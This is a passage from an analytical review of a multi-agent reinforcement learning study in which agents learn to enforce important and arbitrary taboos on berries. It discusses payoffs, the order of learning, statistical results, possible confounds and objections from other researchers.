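| Marked | +15 | 35 | −20 |
| Unmarked | −20 | 35 | −55 |

By these figures, firing raises an agent's expected score only if the chance that the target is marked exceeds 4/7, about 57 per cent. Firing also takes time that the agent could spend eating. A healthy agent has to eat almost four berries to earn the 15 points it gets for a justified hit, while a poisoned one has to eat fifteen. Poisoned agents therefore have more reason to chase violators.

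### Punishment in place of a delayed harm

Suppose an agent eats a berry every ten steps and eats a pink one at step 200. The poison takes effect at step 300, and the agent then loses 3 points on each of the 70 berries it eats before the episode ends, or 210 points in total. With the agents' discount factor of 0.99, the loss is still worth about 11 points at the time of eating, almost three times the value of the pink berry, so an agent that understood the poison would avoid that berry.

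An agent has difficulty working out which berry harmed it. By the time the poison takes effect, the agent has eaten about ten others and may have met several other agents. Its rewards then fall for berries of every colour, so pink ones look no worse than the rest. The training method makes the link even harder to find. The networks learn from sequences of 100 steps, so a pink berry and its first effect never appear in the same sequence.

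A hit from the beam can arrive within a few steps of the agent eating a taboo berry, perhaps before it has eaten anything else. The hit removes 35 points of reward, while the berry provides at most 4. Punishment deters a violation when qf > g, where q is the probability of being punished, f is the fine and g is the gain. Punishing more than about 11 per cent of violations is therefore enough to deter the agent from eating taboo berries, even if it never learns about the poison.

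The agent learns that eating pink berries leads to a loss, not that they are poisonous, so it treats the two taboos as the same kind of rule.

### Enforcement first, compliance later

The researchers trained 15 populations under each of the two conditions with taboos, for about a billion steps. The agents' behaviour changed in a regular order:

1. They stopped hitting unmarked agents, which only lost them points. This happened fastest without rules, where no hit could ever pay.
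2. They hit marked agents more and more often.
3. They ate fewer taboo berries, and justified punishment became rarer because there were fewer violators.

The agents learned compliance last because it depended on enforcement by others. While they were still poor at punishing, they often punished violators much later or not at all, so violators had little to learn from.

Agents spent steadily less time marked. This could reflect either greater compliance or better enforcement, because a hit removes the mark. The number of taboo berries eaten is clearer evidence of compliance.

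| | No rules | Important rule | Silly rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justified punishment | Impossible | Rises, then falls | Rises further, then falls faster |
| Taboo berries eaten | None are taboo | Falls | Higher at first, lower later |
| Time spent poisoned | Does not fall | Falls | Falls further |
| Group's total reward | Lowest after early training | Higher | Highest in the middle of training |

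The groups with two taboos eventually ate fewer taboo berries in total, although twice as many kinds were forbidden.

After the early stages, groups with either one or two taboos earned more than groups without rules, even after subtracting the points lost to punishment. In the example above, an agent loses 210 points each time it is poisoned, while a justified hit reduces the group's total by 20. The group therefore gains even if it takes ten hits to prevent one poisoning.

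### When the extra taboo paid off

The versions of the study describe the benefit of the silly rule differently. According to the abstract of the journal article, the extra taboo "further improves overall returns". The two-page conference version of the preprint is more specific: the rule increases the group's reward only in the intermediate stages of learning.

Köster and colleagues divided training into ten equal periods and, in each period, compared the rewards of groups with one taboo and groups with two. The difference was significant in three periods, which supports the narrower description.

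| Period in the journal article | Period in the 2021 manuscript | t-value | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4th | 3rd | 3.94 | 0.0005 |
| 5th | 4th | 3.26 | 0.003 |
| 6th | 5th | 2.43 | 0.022 |

The t-values are identical in both versions, so the numbering probably differs because one version counts from zero and the other from one. Only the first two differences remain significant after correction for ten comparisons. By the journal's numbering, the benefit occurs between about 300 and 600 million steps.

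"Overall" may simply mean that the measure combines berries, poison and punishment. The researchers did not report a test of total reward over all of training, and the groups with two taboos had no lasting advantage in reward.

They did keep an advantage in avoiding poison. The 2021 manuscript suggests two reasons why this stopped leading to higher rewards. Enforcing a useless rule continually reduces rewards, and the agents may have avoided poison partly by moving more slowly, which would also mean eating fewer good berries.

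The conference version also describes experiments in which the silly rule helped more when groups were larger, when there were more types of berry, and when the poison took longer to act. A larger group puts more potential punishers near each violator, and the other two changes make it harder to trace the harm to the pink berry.

### Agents alone in a room

In the full game, an agent might avoid pink berries because of what the others are doing. To find out what individual agents had learned, the researchers copied them at 20 points during training and placed each copy alone in a room with one berry or one marked agent. The copies could no longer learn, and the researchers measured how long each took to eat the berry or fire at the agent, up to 30 steps.

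Agents trained with either set of rules learned to avoid the poisonous berry, while those trained without rules did not. Agents trained with the silly rule also avoided the harmless taboo berry, even when no other agents were in the room to punish them, so they had learned to avoid the colour itself.

Agents trained with two taboos avoided the poisonous berry more than agents trained with one, and they fired at the marked agent sooner. The presence of more violators in the original game cannot directly explain why they fired sooner, because every agent faced exactly one violator in the test.

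The researchers also checked whether populations that punished more in the first fifth of training had less trouble with poison in the second fifth. A correlation of −1 would mean a perfect inverse relationship.

| Where measured | Important rule | Silly rule |
|---|---|---|
| Full game: punishment and later time poisoned | −0.79 (p = 0.0004) | −0.39 (p = 0.15) |
| Empty room: readiness to punish and later eating of the poisonous berry | −0.86 (p < 0.0001) | −0.46 (p = 0.085) |

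The relationship is strong with one taboo but not statistically significant with two. This may be because nearly all the populations with two taboos punished a lot and ate little poison, which leaves less variation to correlate.

These correlations fit the idea that enforcement leads to compliance, but they don't prove it. A population whose networks happened to learn faster would probably become better both at punishing and at avoiding poison. Testing agents in an empty room doesn't rule this out, because it controls only what they see during the test and not how they learned beforehand.

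### Practice, or just more punishment?

Köster and colleagues attribute the benefit of the silly rule to a difference between enforcing and complying. An agent needs the same skills to enforce any rule, namely noticing a marked agent, chasing it and aiming, but to comply it has to learn which berry each rule forbids. An extra rule therefore gives agents more practice at enforcing all the rules, and better enforcement then helps them learn to obey each one.

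Agents can get a lot of extra practice. If eight agents each eat 100 berries in an episode regardless of colour, and all 24 colours are equally common, they eat about 33 taboo berries under one taboo and 67 under two.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed that silly rules have a different benefit. In their account, the rules show agents how many others punish, which helps them decide whether to stay in the group. The berry agents cannot leave, and the extra rule instead helps them learn how to punish and which actions lead to punishment.

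However, a second taboo also increases the number of times agents get hit. This could help even if nobody became a better punisher, for instance by making agents more hesitant about unfamiliar berries. Two further conditions could separate these explanations, both starting from groups with a taboo on the poisonous berry only:

- **More practice:** the program adds marked dummies that agents can hit for the usual reward. Agents get more practice at punishing, but no learner loses points from these extra hits.
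- **More punishment:** the program itself fines agents for eating one harmless berry, as often and as quickly as agents in the silly-rule groups punish it. Learners receive the extra punishment, but nobody gets extra practice at giving it.

If practice is responsible, agents should learn to avoid poison faster with the dummies but not with the automatic fines. Making pink berries twice as common wouldn't show whether practice or punishment is responsible, because it would increase both. Köster and colleagues don't report using dummies, automatic fines, or any other control that matches the frequency of punishment. The test with a single marked agent favours their explanation, but it can't distinguish greater skill from a greater tendency to fire.

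The design also makes practice with one rule as easy as possible to transfer to the other. Both violations produce the same mark, so an agent that has learned to recognise one kind of violator can already recognise the other. Outside the simulation, spotting a breach of a dress code may be poor practice for spotting fraud. Giving each violation its own mark could test whether practice still transfers when the violations look different.

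Recent work with language models does not test the practice explanation either. Li et al. and Wynn et al. used arbitrary rules so that models could not rely on rules they already knew. The newcomers in these studies had to learn to comply but never had to punish anyone.

### Marks and rewards supplied by the designers

The agents did not decide which berries were taboo, unlike the learners that classify violations from a public record of punishment. Köster and colleagues compare this arrangement with medieval Iceland, where an official called the law speaker could declare an act unlawful but ordinary citizens had to enforce the law. The program marked every violation without error, so agents never had to judge a doubtful case.

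The program also rewards agents for punishing. Without that reward, the shooter would lose 20 points for every hit, and agents would have no more reason to fire than those in groups without rules. Köster and colleagues acknowledge that they supplied a "hefty reward" and did not show that punishment would evolve. They suggest that if agents also received a mark for failing to punish a violator, others would learn to punish them too, but they did not test this.

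The results show that adding a pointless rule can temporarily do more good than harm in a group that already rewards its members for punishing whatever it forbids. They therefore don't explain why human societies have silly rules.

### Does it matter that this is not a social dilemma?

Dasgupta and Musolesi object that individual and group interests do not conflict in the berry world. Berries are plentiful, and an agent that eats a poisonous one harms mainly itself. Avoiding poison therefore serves the agent's own interests, whereas cooperating in a social dilemma means giving something up for others.

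The objection correctly describes the poisonous berry, but the harmless berry provides the best reply. Eating the harmless berry earns an agent 4 points, so the only reason to avoid it is that others will punish the agent. The agents still learned to avoid it. An independent learner receives only its own rewards, so an action's harm to others makes no difference to it unless that harm affects those rewards. It therefore faces much the same problem when it learns not to defect. In both cases, it has to give up a rewarding action because punishment makes that action less rewarding.

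Studies of real social dilemmas support this part of the reply. For example, Dasgupta and Musolesi's learners came to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma when punishing defectors increased the punisher's reward.

The reply is less convincing when applied to enforcement. In a dilemma over scarce resources, agents can gain by hitting rivals whatever those rivals have done, as they did in Gathering. Plentiful berries remove that motive, which probably helped the agents stop punishing unmarked targets so early. If berries were scarce, a second taboo might give agents more practice at justified punishment, but they would also have a reason to keep hitting agents that had broken no rule. Köster and colleagues did not test their silly rule with scarce berries.
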